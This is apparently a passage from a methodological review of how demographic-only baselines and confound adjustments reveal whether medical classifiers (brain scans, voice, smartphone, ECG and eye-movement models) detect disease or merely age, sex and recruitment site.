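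### Did scans add anything to the personal data?

Eloyan and colleagues tested this on a random held-out subset of the training participants. With personal data alone, one of their methods scored 71% of the available points, and adding scans raised this to 75%. For another method, the score rose from 73% to 78%.

The gains look less impressive when split into sensitivity and specificity. In the first method, adding scans raised specificity from 89% to 97% but lowered sensitivity from 44% to 35%. In the second, specificity rose from 71% to 84% and sensitivity fell from 69% to 53%. Balanced accuracy therefore fell slightly in both, from 66.5% to 66% and from 70% to 68.5%. The models with scans earned more points largely because they labelled more people as typically developing, the most common label. The final Hopkins entry also favoured that label, correctly classifying 94% of the typically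 developing people in the competition but only 21% of those with ADHD.

Even a real gain might not have come from brain activity. The second method used the 20 points in each scan where the signal varied most, which were mainly around the edge of the brain and in the fluid. The team suspected that the method was detecting small head movements that remained after the usual corrections. Fidgeting in a scanner may well be related to ADHD, but there are cheaper ways to measure it. Comparing a model with a baseline built from age, sex, IQ and site would not show whether the model relied on head movement.

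### Newer models on the same data

Researchers still use the dataset but select different people from it, which changes the score a model has to beat. *Rhamba* (2026) keeps all 973 participants, which gives a majority-class rate of 62.8%. *A graph neural network approach to investigate brain critical states over neurodevelopment* (2025) excludes people who moved too much, leaving 242 controls and 111 people with ADHD, for a rate of 68.6%. An accuracy of 70% would be 7.2 percentage points above the majority-class rate in the first study but only 1.4 points above it in the second.

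Some newer models combine scans with personal data. *Transforming 3D MRI to 2D Feature Maps Using Pre-Trained Models for Diagnosis* (2025) uses anatomical scans along with age, sex, IQ, handedness and other diagnoses, so its accuracy can't be credited to the scans unless the personal data is also scored separately. *Enhancing Psychologists' Understanding through Explainable Deep Learning Framework for ADHD Diagnosis* (2026) describes the dataset's table of personal details, which also includes ADHD symptom scores and medication status. A baseline should leave out the symptom scores and medication status because they nearly give away the diagnosis.

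Bousmaha, Meribai and colleagues (2026) report the highest recent score in *Robust Multi-Site ADHD Classification via GraphSAGE-Based Functional Connectivity Modeling from rs-fMRI*. Their model analyses how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together, and it reached an accuracy of 0.89 and an AUC of 0.96 on data from seven sites. Two of these were Pittsburgh and Washington University, whose participants in the training release were all typically developing, so recognising those sites would help a model. But 0.89 is far above anything the 2011 teams got from personal data, so site and sex are unlikely to explain the whole score. The abstract compares the model with existing methods but gives no result for personal data alone.

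In *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN*, Rao, Babu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on brain maps from 768 people. It was 74.80% accurate in cross-validation, 5.65 percentage points above the best earlier model of its type. In 2012, the Alberta team reached 75.0% using personal data, on a slightly different selection of people. The new study's tables compare the network with earlier scan models and reduced versions of itself, but not with a personal-data baseline.

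In a more demanding test in the same study, the network was trained on six sites and tested on people at the seventh. Accuracy averaged 76.54% across the five sites that had both patients and controls. The network could not have learned the share of patients at a site it had never seen. Sex could still have helped, but according to Colby and colleagues' counts, labelling every boy at those sites as having ADHD and every girl as typically developing would be right only 61% of the time. This result therefore supports the claim that the network detects something beyond site and sex better than the cross-validation score does, though head movement remains a possible explanation. Oddly, the network did better at unfamiliar sites than in ordinary cross-validation, which included the two sites without patients that should have been easy.

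## How can one tell whether anything beyond demographics was learned?

When a demographic-only baseline performs as well as the task model, the task model may or may not have learned something beyond demographics. To find out, researchers can check whether the task model still distinguishes patients from healthy people of the same age and sex. Shukla and colleagues did this in several ways with the Bridge2AI Voice Dataset, a public collection of recordings from 833 people at five clinical sites in the United States and Canada.

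The voice model did about as well as age alone, scoring 0.843 against 0.875 for Parkinson's disease and 0.895 against 0.905 for dementia. The patients were older than the healthy people by an average of 27.5 years in the Parkinson's comparison and 30.2 years in the dementia comparison. Both comparisons used almost the same 148 healthy people, so they reflect the same flaw in the dataset.

The table shows the Parkinson's result as the researchers removed one explanation after another. The last column is this report's own estimate of the AUC of a rule that labels every Canadian a patient, calculated from the study's published counts with the earlier formula for binary attributes.

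| People compared | Patients, healthy | Voice model | Age alone | Country alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 106, 147 | 0.843 | 0.875 | 0.79 |
| Aged 60 to 80 | 84, 45 | 0.787 | 0.568 | 0.77 |
| Aged 60 to 80, model retrained | 84, 45 | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.77 |
| Aged 60 to 80, US only | 39, 45 | 0.726 | not reported | 0.50 |
| Aged 60 to 80, US only, matched | 28, 28 | 0.760 | 0.504 | 0.50 |

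### Restricting the age range

The simplest test keeps the model's existing predictions and recalculates the AUC for people in a narrow age range. Between ages 60 and 80, the patients were on average only 1.4 years older than the healthy people. The AUC for age alone fell almost to chance, while the voice model's was 0.787. The difference of about 0.22 had a 95% interval from 0.089 to 0.361, so age can't account for the voice model's score in this group. Restricting the age range excluded 102 of the 147 healthy people, most of whom were too young.

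Shukla and colleagues attribute the voice model's drop in AUC from 0.843 to 0.787 to age confounding. That is probably part of the reason, but older healthy people may also be harder to distinguish from patients, because age roughens and weakens the voice. If so, a model that had never used age as a shortcut would also lose some AUC. The size of the drop therefore doesn't measure how much the model relied on age.

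The model in this test had been trained on the full group, including young volunteers, so the researchers trained a new one on only the 129 people aged 60 to 80. This gave it little chance to learn the difference between old and young voices. Its AUC was 0.798, close to the original model's 0.787. But 129 people are very few for a network with 86 million parameters, and the new model's AUC varied from 0.667 to 0.889 across the five folds.

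### The Canadian patients

Neither test controls for country. Of the 84 Parkinson's patients aged 60 to 80, 45 were Canadian, and none of the healthy people were. A classifier that used only country would therefore have an AUC of 0.77, about the same as either voice model. A voice model might detect country from the microphone, the room or the speaker's accent. Retraining doesn't solve this, because the new model could learn the same difference from its own training data.

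When the researchers left out the Canadians, the AUC fell to 0.726. Because an AUC is an average over pairs of one patient and one healthy person, the published figures imply that the model ranked Canadian patients above healthy people about 84% of the time, compared with 73% for American patients. The model may have picked up something about the Canadian recordings, or the Canadian patients may have been more severely ill. The dataset includes a measure of how advanced each person's Parkinson's disease is, but the researchers didn't use it.

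Shukla and colleagues consider 0.726 their least confounded estimate. They don't give an interval for it, but a standard formula gives roughly 0.62 to 0.84, so the model probably detects something besides age and country. It might still be detecting which clinic the data came from. The dataset doesn't identify the four American sites, and if one of them supplied most of the patients and another most of the volunteers, the Canadian problem would recur on a smaller scale.

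For dementia, these data cannot show whether the voice model detected the disease or the country of recording. Among people aged 60 to 80, the model had an AUC of 0.809 and age alone 0.598, a statistically significant difference much like the one for Parkinson's. But 48 of the 50 patients in that range were Canadian, so country alone would have an AUC of 0.98. A model that recognised Canadian recordings moderately well and detected nothing about dementia could have reached 0.809. Leaving out the Canadians leaves two patients, too few to test anything.

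### Matching patients with healthy people

Restricting the age range leaves any age differences within that range and does nothing about sex. Matching is stricter. Shukla and colleagues calculated a propensity score for each person, which is the estimated probability of being a patient given only age and sex. They then paired each American patient aged 60 to 80 with the closest-scoring healthy person not already paired, and dropped patients who had no close match. This left 28 pairs from 39 patients.

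The voice model clearly beat age alone in the earlier paired test, which used these same pairs. This is the study's best evidence that the model learned something beyond demographics, because it accounts for age, sex and country together. It is also the least precise, because it comes from only 56 people. The rise from 0.726 to 0.760 means little, since those 56 are a subset of the 84 people in the previous test.

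A claim that groups are matched needs checking, as Kafentzis and Arvaniti found when they used matching in their study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The original publication described the patients and the healthy group as matched on age, with averages of 72.04 and 72.13. When Kafentzis and Arvaniti counted each person once and left out one participant with an extreme number of recordings, the averages were 72.7 and 64.7. The original figures were probably averages over recordings. The excluded participant, a healthy 80-year-old, had supplied 306 of the 1,246 recordings and raised the healthy group's average.

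Kafentzis and Arvaniti then drew 2,000 matched groups of about 24 pairs each, with the members of each pair at most two years apart in age. Age had an AUC of 0.510 in these groups. The best voice model trained without age had an AUC of 0.717, with an interval from 0.552 to 0.859. Models trained with age as an input did worse on the same people, at 0.531 to 0.679. Kafentzis and Arvaniti conclude that these models had relied on age and learned less from the voice. A test of what can be predicted from voice alone should therefore use a model trained without age, rather than just removing age afterwards.

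They also warn against using a trained age-only model to check that the matching worked. Cross-validation can distort such a model's score when age carries no information. If a held-out fold happens to contain many patients, the training data contain fewer, so the model predicts a slightly lower risk for that fold even though more of the people in it are ill. This can push the baseline's AUC below 0.5 and exaggerate the voice model's lead. Ranking people directly by age, without training a model, avoids the problem.

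### Why averaging the two models helped

On the full Parkinson's group, Shukla and colleagues also averaged the voice model's output with that of a model using age and sex. The average had an AUC of 0.924, well above the 0.843 and 0.869 of the two models alone.

This is possible because two models can have similar AUCs and make different mistakes. For example, the demographic model ranks a healthy 75-year-old woman with a steady voice above many patients because of her age, but the voice model gives her a low score, and averaging the two moves her below most of those patients. A 55-year-old patient with a strong tremor moves up. If the voice model had only produced a rough estimate of age, averaging would have added almost nothing. If both models' scores followed bell curves and their errors were unrelated, averaging would have raised the AUC to about 0.93, which is close to the actual result.

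The researchers conclude from the 0.924 that the voice model captures information beyond demographics. They are right if "demographics" means age and sex, but the extra information may not be about Parkinson's disease. In the full group, 62 of the 106 patients were Canadian, and a model that detected Canadian recordings would also make different mistakes from one that used age. The same average for Americans only would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it.

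A model can score higher than age alone without having learned to detect the disease. In the same study, the AUC rose to 0.942, the highest in the paper, when the researchers used every available speaking task instead of the eight in the main analysis. They suspect that the model benefited from differences in which tasks people had completed, since older or sicker people may skip the demanding ones. A reader who knew only that age alone scored 0.875 might have taken the 0.942 as proof that the model detects the disease.

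The researchers also tested the model on an earlier release of the dataset, which contains many of the same people's recordings, processed differently. The AUC was only 0.618, which they interpret as a sign that the model depends on fine details of the processing. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because on the earlier release the model had to distinguish 61 people with Parkinson's disease from 381 without it. The healthy group has only 148 members, so more than 230 of the 381 must have come from outside it. Parkinson's disease may be harder to distinguish from other illnesses than from good health.

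### Earlier warnings from the mPower study

Researchers had already met most of these problems in data from mPower, an iPhone study of Parkinson's disease that began in 2015. American adults could join from home, report whether they had a diagnosis, and record themselves speaking, walking and tapping the screen. Young phone owners were keen to take part. *Crowdsourcing digital health measures to predict Parkinson's disease severity* (Sieberts, Schaff and colleagues, 2021) reports an average age in the training data of 60.6 for patients and 34.7 for everyone else. From those figures, the bell-curve formula gives an AUC of about 0.93 for age alone.

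In *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018), Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues tried to measure how much this mattered for the walking data. They sorted people into six groups by age and sex, shuffled the labels within each group, and retrained their classifiers. An older man might receive another older man's label, but never a young woman's. The shuffling broke the direct link between a person's walk and the diagnosis but kept the diagnosis linked to age and sex. The classifiers still had an AUC of around 0.7, compared with over 0.81 with the real labels. From this, the researchers estimated an unconfounded AUC of about 0.66.

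That estimate may be too low. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues, 2019) showed that the method can misjudge the influence of age when the disease also affects the measurements. Older groups contain more patients, so their average walk partly reflects the disease. Shuffling labels within groups doesn't remove that difference between the groups, so the method counts some of the disease's effect as an effect of age.

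Brenner, van Alen and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Parkinson's Disease from Voice*, trained classifiers on the mPower voice recordings. With one set of sound features, accuracy was 83.2% when the same person's recordings could appear in both the training and test data, and 71.3% when they could not. The team then discarded recordings until the patients and healthy people were similar in age and sex. Accuracy was 61.4% with half the data left and 56.2% with a fifth left.

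A smaller dataset usually makes a classifier worse, so Brenner and colleagues also discarded recordings at random. Accuracy was 70.2% with half the data and 67.8% with a fifth, so the loss of data explains only a small part of the drop. But the team also evened out the numbers of patients and healthy people in the balanced subsets and not in the random ones. That lowers the majority-class rate, so the remaining drop isn't entirely due to age and sex. Reporting the AUC alongside accuracy would help separate the effect of class balance from that of age and sex.

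Balancing age and sex also doesn't address the first drop, from 83.2% to 71.3%. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) give an extreme example in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*. They took 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 men of the same ages without it, each with at least 100 voice recordings, and split every man's recordings between the training and test data. They then shuffled the labels among the men, so the labels no longer showed who had Parkinson's, and retrained the classifier many times. The AUC was typically about 0.95, and the real labels gave no better result, because the classifier was recognising individual men. A baseline using age and sex would have scored 0.5 on this group, so comparing the classifier with it would have wrongly suggested that the classifier had learned to detect Parkinson's.

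Other researchers continued to report high scores from mPower. *A mobile-assisted voice condition analysis system for Parkinson’s disease* lists three such studies, including one with 95.8% accuracy on 18,210 recordings, and notes that none of them balanced the groups by age and sex.

In the competition that Sieberts and colleagues describe, teams submitted measurements derived from a walking test, and the organisers tested how well these distinguished patients from healthy people of similar age. A baseline using age and gender had an AUC of 0.627. Of the 36 entries, 14 scored higher, but only two did so by a statistically significant margin, partly because the test set was small. The best entry had an AUC of 0.868. Among people over 75, the baseline beat all the leading entries.

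### What Shukla and colleagues want studies to report

None of the 13 Parkinson's voice studies that Shukla and colleagues reviewed reported an age-restricted result. They propose that every study of this kind should:

- give the ages of patients and healthy people separately
- train and test a demographic-only baseline on the same splits as the main model
- report the main model's performance within a restricted age range, alongside the overall result

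These rules would take almost no effort to follow. They would not have revealed the Canadian problem, though, so a study with several sites should also report how many patients and healthy people came from each.

Some speech researchers had already run such a baseline. *Spoken Language Biomarkers for Detecting Cognitive Impairment* (2017) tested models on 92 people and found an AUC of 0.90 for sound features, against 0.74 for demographics. When the researchers trained the demographic model on a larger group and tested it on the same 92 people, its AUC rose to 0.79. The sound features still did better, but their lead shrank by almost a third because the baseline had more training data.

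The rules would also help readers of newer work on the Bridge2AI recordings. The model in *Unifying Acoustic Features and Text with Multimodal LLMs for Neurodegenerative Screening* (2026) estimates the stage of Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from sound features, a transcript, and the person's age and gender. Because it is a combined model, its score has to be compared with a demographic-only baseline before anyone can attribute the result to the voice.

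### Adjusting the data without discarding people

Matching is expensive when the groups differ greatly, because most people have no counterpart. Several methods try to keep everyone.

One method is weighting, which counts a healthy 70-year-old in a group of mostly young volunteers as more than one person, and a healthy 25-year-old as less than one, until the weighted groups have similar ages. No one is dropped, but the result can depend heavily on a few people with large weights, which makes the effective sample smaller. The weights also come from a statistical model, which may be wrong. On the mPower walking data, Chaibub Neto and colleagues found in a 2018 paper that matching removed the influence of age and sex but weighting only reduced it, probably because the formula behind the weights didn't fit the real relationship between age and diagnosis.

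Another method, confound regression, changes the measurements instead. For each feature, such as pitch, the researcher fits a straight line that predicts the feature from age, then subtracts the prediction. The remainder, called a residual, is how far each person's pitch lies above or below what is typical for that age. The classifier trains on these residuals. The method keeps the full sample and is very common in brain imaging and medicine.

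The adjustment can also backfire. When Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied it to walking data from 3,944 mPower participants, the AUC rose. The four features that had mattered least to the classifier became the most important, and these were the features most strongly related to age after the adjustment.

One of them was a yes-or-no feature, which makes it easy to see what went wrong. Suppose such a feature is 0 for most people, and the fitted line predicts 0.16 at age 30 and 0.22 at age 60. After subtraction, a 30-year-old with a 0 has a residual of −0.16 and a 60-year-old with a 0 has −0.22. These two people had identical values before the adjustment, but now the age of anyone who started with a 0 can be worked out from the residual. The correlation between the residuals and age is zero, as intended, because the people who started with a 1 offset those who started with a 0. But a decision-tree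 model can split the data at −0.19 and separate the young from the old among people who started with a 0.

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) studied this problem systematically in *Confound-leakage*. Their model for detecting ADHD from 6,016 speech features in 126 people had an AUC of 0.71. After they regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score, the AUC rose to 0.86. This increase could be mistaken for evidence that the adjustment had removed noise and revealed the real signal.

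The researchers shuffled each feature among the participants so that the speech data were unrelated to diagnosis. They then regressed out the depression score, which was strongly correlated with ADHD, and trained the model again. It should have scored 0.5, but it scored 0.84. The regression had added information about depression to the shuffled features, and the model had used that information to predict ADHD. This happened because the features had lopsided distributions, not because they were yes-or-no features. When a distribution is lopsided, subtracting a straight-line prediction can move one group's values into a gap between another group's values.

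Most of the leakage here came from the depression score, so the example doesn't show that regressing out age and sex is always dangerous. The risk depends on how strongly the variable is related to the label, and in the Bridge2AI data age is related to it very strongly. Hamdan and colleagues also found that the leak grows with the number of features. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* may show the same problem with ordinary demographics. Predictions of scores on a cognitive test improved after the researchers regressed out sex, age and education. They attribute this to leakage, but the improvement was small and they can't rule out other causes.

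Hamdan and colleagues advise comparing results with and without the adjustment, and repeating the analysis with shuffled features if the score rises. A good score on the shuffled features is strong evidence of a leak, but a poor one doesn't rule it out. They found no leakage with linear models, which can't split the data at −0.19 and treat the two sides differently. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, add that researchers often regress out every variable they have recorded, assuming this can do no harm. They recommend measuring the bias that each choice of variables produces.

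### Testing the predictions for traces of age

Researchers can also examine a finished model's predictions without altering the data. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) introduced the partial confounder test for this purpose. The test starts by assuming that predictions are unrelated to age among people with the same label. That assumption looks doubtful if older patients get higher scores than younger patients, or older healthy people get higher scores than younger ones. The test repeatedly shuffles the ages while preserving their relationship with the label, and checks whether the real ages are more closely related to the predictions than the shuffled ones are.

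The full confounder test starts from the opposite assumption, that the model's predictions depend entirely on age. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* uses both tests on predictions from brain scans. Rejecting the earlier test's assumption indicates that age influences the predictions, and rejecting the full test's assumption indicates that something else does too. Both assumptions can be rejected for the same model, and they probably would be for the Bridge2AI voice model.

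These tests use everyone in the sample and don't require a new model. But a small study may fail to detect a real influence, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the model ignores demographics. A significant result can also occur when the model doesn't use them. For example, older patients may have had Parkinson's disease for longer, in which case a model that detects only the disease would still give them higher scores. Spisak applied the partial test to models trained on brain scans from 1,865 people and found that standard methods of removing confounders had failed in several cases.

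### Training the model to rely less on age

A final option is to change the training. *Deconfounding age effects with fair representation learning when assessing dementia* (2018) was an early attempt at this, using spoken descriptions of a picture. The researchers had to exclude 79 of their 473 descriptions because the speaker's age was missing.

One common version, adversarial training, adds a second network that is trained to predict a person's age from the main network's internal calculations. The main network learns to make this harder while still predicting the label. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* that this may remove too much information about age, because age can carry real medical information.

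Their alternative uses the pattern of the model's errors. After one pass through a set of chest X-rays, the model made smaller errors on older people than on younger ones if they had the disease, and larger errors if they didn't, as one would expect from a model that treats old age as a sign of illness. For people with the disease and people without it, the method fits a line relating error size to age, and adds the square of the slope to the quantity minimised in training. The model can then reduce that quantity by making its errors depend less on age.

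Among people with the same label in one X-ray collection, an ordinary model's odds of flagging a person changed by an average of 32% per decade of age. The penalty reduced this change to 21%, and in a second collection it reduced the change from 18% to 8%. The AUC fell by less than 0.004 in both. Adversarial training worked fairly well on the first collection when the training and test patients were similar in age, but it lost almost all its benefit when the test patients were much older.

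The penalty reduces the influence of age but doesn't remove it, and it requires data from people of many ages both with and without the disease. Kurian and colleagues weaken it automatically whenever a batch of training images covers too narrow a range of ages. The Bridge2AI data would provide little age variation among patients, because 102 of the 106 people with Parkinson's disease were between 55 and 85.

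## What does a baseline near chance, or well below the task model, show?

If age and sex predict the label no better than chance, they can't on their own explain the task model's score. How reassuring this is depends on how many people took part and which variables the baseline included.

Kayış and Gedizlioğlu (2026), in *Leveraging point-of-view camera and MediaPipe for objective hyperactivity assessment in preschool ADHD*, studied 51 children aged 48 to 60 months. A child psychiatrist judged 20 to be at risk of hyperactivity and 31 not. Each child sat three metres from a teacher, who read a three-minute story while wearing glasses with a built-in camera. Software located 33 points on the child's body in each frame and added up how far each part moved. A classifier trained on these totals correctly classified 43 of the 51 children (84.3%). The same type of classifier trained on age and sex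 correctly classified 30 (58.8%), one fewer than calling every child "not at risk" would have.

The participant table shows that age and sex gave the baseline little information about risk. The two groups' average ages differed by less than a week, which gives an AUC of 0.51. Boys made up 14 of the 20 at-risk children and 15 of the other 31, so sex alone has an AUC of 0.61. A rule that labels every boy at risk and every girl not at risk would be right about 14 boys and 16 girls, or 30 children in total. The baseline was also right about 30, so it may have learned this rule.

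The movement model misclassified 8 children and the baseline misclassified 21. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur only about one time in 40, even in the least favourable case for McNemar's test, where they never misclassify the same child. The researchers reported the best of five types of classifier, but the other four still had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.77. Movement therefore probably predicts the psychiatrist's judgement better than age and sex do, as expected for a condition partly defined by moving a lot.

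### How a baseline can score below 0.5

The age-and-sex model had an AUC of 0.59 when Kayış and Gedizlioğlu averaged the AUCs from the five folds, but 0.42 when they pooled the predictions. The movement model's AUCs were 0.91 and 0.83, respectively.

The age-and-sex baseline's AUC of 0.42 may come from the cross-validation problem that Kafentzis and Arvaniti warned about, which can push even an informative baseline below 0.5. For example, suppose we score each child in this study by the share of the *other* children of the same sex who are at risk. For an at-risk boy, that is 13 of the other 28 boys, or 46%. For a boy who is not at risk, it is 14 of 28, or 50%. Every at-risk boy therefore ranks below every boy who isn't at risk, and the same happens among the girls (24% against 29%). Of the 620 possible pairs of an at-risk child and one who isn't, only the 14 × 16 = 224 that match an at-risk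 boy with a girl who is not at risk are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.36.

Ranking the same children directly by sex gives 0.61, because children of the same sex tie. Leaving each child out of the training data turns each of these ties into a loss.

With five folds the effect is weaker, because one model scores all the children in a fold and ties between them remain. An average over folds uses only pairs within the same fold, which is probably why it came to 0.59, close to the value expected from sex alone. About four-fifths of the pairs in the pooled figure compare children from different folds. The 0.42 is therefore not evidence that sex was uninformative. It is fairer to compare the movement model's 0.83 with the 0.61 from ranking children by sex. The movement model then leads by 0.22, with a rough 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.40.

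### How much a small study can miss

With 20 children in one group and 31 in the other, a useless predictor would have an AUC between 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of studies. A demographic variable with a true AUC of 0.66 would therefore go undetected about half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, a variable would need a true AUC of about 0.73. For age, that would mean an average gap of three months between the groups, when the children's ages span only twelve months.

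One group was 70% boys and the other 48%, a large imbalance, but the paper states that the groups did not differ in sex because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). A study would need nearly 80 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. An AUC calculated from the participant table is more useful here than a p-value because it measures the size of the imbalance, while the p-value also depends on the number of participants.

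The same near-chance score is much stronger evidence in a large study. Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, tried to predict heart attacks among people who came to Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. They worried that their network might recognise the electrocardiogram (ECG) machine, since some machines might be used on sicker patients. So they trained another model on only the machine's brand, software version, location and cart number, and it had an AUC of 0.495. The test data covered 12,743 visits, and a heart attack followed about 740 of them, so a useless predictor would usually score between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. Any link this model could find between these details and heart attacks must be very weak.

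### What can hide behind a baseline of 0.5

The preschool groups might have differed in more than age and sex. Filming everyone at one school, in one room, with one teacher removed most differences in site and equipment, but the researchers did not adjust for body size. They acknowledge that, because their software measured distance, a child with longer arms and legs would get a higher total for the same fidget. They also excluded seven children whose psychiatric evaluation disagreed with their classroom behaviour. These were probably the hardest cases, and a demographic baseline cannot show how much excluding them raised the score.

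A variable can also be useless alone and valuable in combination. Suppose the patients and the healthy people in a study of walking have the same average age, with a standard deviation of 10 years. Everyone walks 0.01 metres per second slower for each extra year of age, and the disease slows people by another 0.1. Other differences between people have a standard deviation of 0.05. If everything follows a bell curve, the scores are:

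| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.50 |
| Walking speed | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.92 |

Speed alone does only moderately well because a slow walker may be either ill or old. A model given both speed and age can compare each person's speed with the normal speed for their age. A task model that could estimate age from gait could make the same comparison without being given anyone's age. It would then be relying on age, but legitimately, to interpret speed.

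A shortcut can also depend on a combination of variables that don't predict the disease individually. For example, one clinic might recruit elderly patients and young volunteers, while another recruits the same number of young patients and elderly volunteers. Age and clinic would each have an AUC of 0.5 alone, but together they would identify every patient. A voice model that detected both the speaker's age and the clinic's microphone could score 1.0 without learning anything about the disease. Only a baseline with both variables and an interaction term would detect this.

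Language researchers learned a similar lesson from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained models that never saw the premise. These models should have done no better than guessing, but they clearly beat the majority-class rate on several of the ten datasets, and were about twice as accurate on one widely used dataset. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues, such as using words like "nobody" in contradictions.

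This baseline can reveal a flaw in a dataset by scoring high, but a low score shows only that this particular baseline found nothing to exploit, and the dataset may still be flawed. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that a model could find only by reading both the premise and the hypothesis, so no baseline limited to one of them could detect the patterns. They then found patterns of this kind in real data. When they gave a hypothesis-only model some trivial clues from the premise, it solved 15% of the examples that researchers had considered hard.

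### A baseline that may have been too weak

Such combinations may matter in a study of smartphones and memory. Shen, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Cognitive Impairment from Passive Smartphone Sensing*, followed 36 people aged 65 and over, 12 of whom were cognitively impaired. A neural network trained on month-long records of typing, walking, travel and phone use had an AUC of 0.660, compared with 0.656 for a logistic regression on age, sex and years of education.

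The network scored higher than the baseline on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (0.604 against 0.473). Random guessing would score about 0.33 here. Precision is the share of the people a model flags who are impaired, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The area summarises precision across all possible cutoffs. Two models can have equal AUCs and differ on this measure because it gives more weight to the people with the highest scores.

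The participant details suggest that a demographic baseline could have scored higher than 0.656. The impaired participants averaged 18.2 years of education (standard deviation 1.5) and the others 16.3 (1.9). The bell-curve formula gives an AUC of 0.78 for education alone, with *more* schooling predicting impairment. This is a rough estimate from 12 impaired people, but it is well above the network's 0.660. The direction is odd, since people with more education tend to do better on memory tests. It may be due to chance, or to the diagnosis, because the neuropsychologist used test results adjusted for demographics, and such adjustments usually set higher expected scores for more educated people.

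Shen and colleagues then raised the network's AUC to 0.756, mostly by giving more weight, for each person they tested, to training participants of similar age, sex and education. They suggest that this emphasised the behaviour of similar people, which would make sense if, for example, slow typing meant something different at 85 than at 66.

The improvement could also come from the demographic matching. The weights rise so steeply with similarity that someone 0.2 units away from the test person, on the study's scale of demographic distance, counts about 90 times as much as someone 2 units away. If the closest match is impaired, the network trains largely on that person's data and may lean towards predicting impairment whatever the phone recorded. The paper describes three impaired women with the same education and ages less than two years apart. A demographic-only model that copied the labels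 of the closest matches might also have improved on 0.656, but the researchers didn't test one.

### Why the gap is not a share

More often, the baseline is clearly above chance and the task model is clearly better. In the eye-movement study of Parkinson's disease, for example, age and sex gave 63.1% accuracy and eye movements gave 77.4%. Wang and colleagues write that the difference reflects "the contribution of microsaccade features alone" (microsaccades are the tiny eye movements they measured).

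The eye-movement model could have picked up some of the same information as the baseline. Its accuracy was about 23 percentage points above the majority-class rate of 54.8%. If the model made no use of sex, all 23 points came from other information in the eye movements. If men's and women's eyes move differently, some of those points may have come from sex. The 14-point gap between the model and the baseline is the same in both cases, so it cannot be the share of the performance that is due to the disease.

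Testing the model within each sex would be more informative. A model that had learned only to recognise men would fail to separate patients from healthy people in either group. The researchers give no separate results for men and women.

Some of the gap may also come from how they filtered the data. They discarded eye movements of extreme size or speed, but set the limits separately for patients and healthy people. The patients' movements varied more, so their limits were looser. In the filtered data, 13.6% of the patients' movements were at least one degree across, compared with 0.6% of the healthy people's. Much of this difference may be real, but an unusually large movement was more likely to pass the filter if it came from a patient. A doctor could not apply the same filter to a new person without already knowing the diagnosis. The age-and-sex baseline can't reveal this problem, because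 it doesn't use eye-movement data.

### Measuring what the signal adds

A combined model avoids some of this confusion. Its gain over the demographic-only baseline is called the incremental value of the signal.

The gain depends heavily on how good the baseline already is. Suppose a signal has an AUC of 0.80 alone and is unrelated to age and sex among people with the same label. If all the scores follow bell curves, we can calculate the best AUC for the combination. Let z be the number for which Φ(z) equals the AUC, where Φ is the bell-curve function from the earlier formula for age. This z is proportional to the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. For unrelated scores the squares of these distances add up, so

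z² (combined) = z² (baseline) + z² (signal)

| Baseline | Signal | Combined | Incremental value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.04 |

The signal is equally informative in every row, so a small incremental value can mean either that the signal mostly repeats information already in age and sex, or that age and sex left little room for improvement.

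Researchers sometimes add age and sex to the task model instead, to see whether its score rises. *Deep learning-based prediction of cervical canal stenosis from mid-sagittal T2-weighted MRI* (Rhee, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for a model that detects a narrowed spinal canal in neck scans. The AUC was 0.95 with or without age and sex, even though the people with narrowing were 9.4 years older on average and more often men.

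This result shows little about whether the model used age. Based on the published averages, age and sex together would have an AUC of about 0.70. Adding independent information of that quality to a model with an AUC of 0.95 would raise it only to 0.96, a gain too small to detect in a test of 765 people. A model that had learned only age would also gain nothing from being given age again. The gap between 0.70 and 0.95 is better evidence that the network detected narrowing. This is also plausible because a specialist assigned the labels by looking for a compressed spinal cord in the same kind of images.

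### Adding age and sex to the heart-attack model

Nyström and colleagues had a more specific reason to run this reverse test. They first trained networks to estimate age and sex from about 800,000 ECGs of other patients, then retrained them to predict heart attacks. This pre-training improved the predictions a lot. But heart attacks followed 9.8% of visits by people over 74 and only 0.8% of visits by people under 46, so the networks might have improved only by getting better at estimating age, which any hospital already has on file.

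To check, the researchers gave a logistic regression each network's score along with the patient's recorded age and sex. These are the AUCs for one of the best networks:

| | Network alone | With age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Without pre-training | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Pre-trained on age | 0.852 | 0.850 |

Recorded age and sex helped the first network but not the second, which had presumably already extracted most of that information from the ECG. Giving both networks the patient's recorded age and sex reduced the lead from pre-training from 0.059 to 0.036. The researchers conclude that age and sex do not appear to be shortcuts. They are right that recorded age and sex can't account for the whole improvement, but the smaller lead suggests that these variables account for some of it.

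The paper doesn't give a score for age and sex alone, but the heart-attack rates for its four age bands and for men and women imply an AUC of about 0.69. Even the network without pre-training scored well above that.

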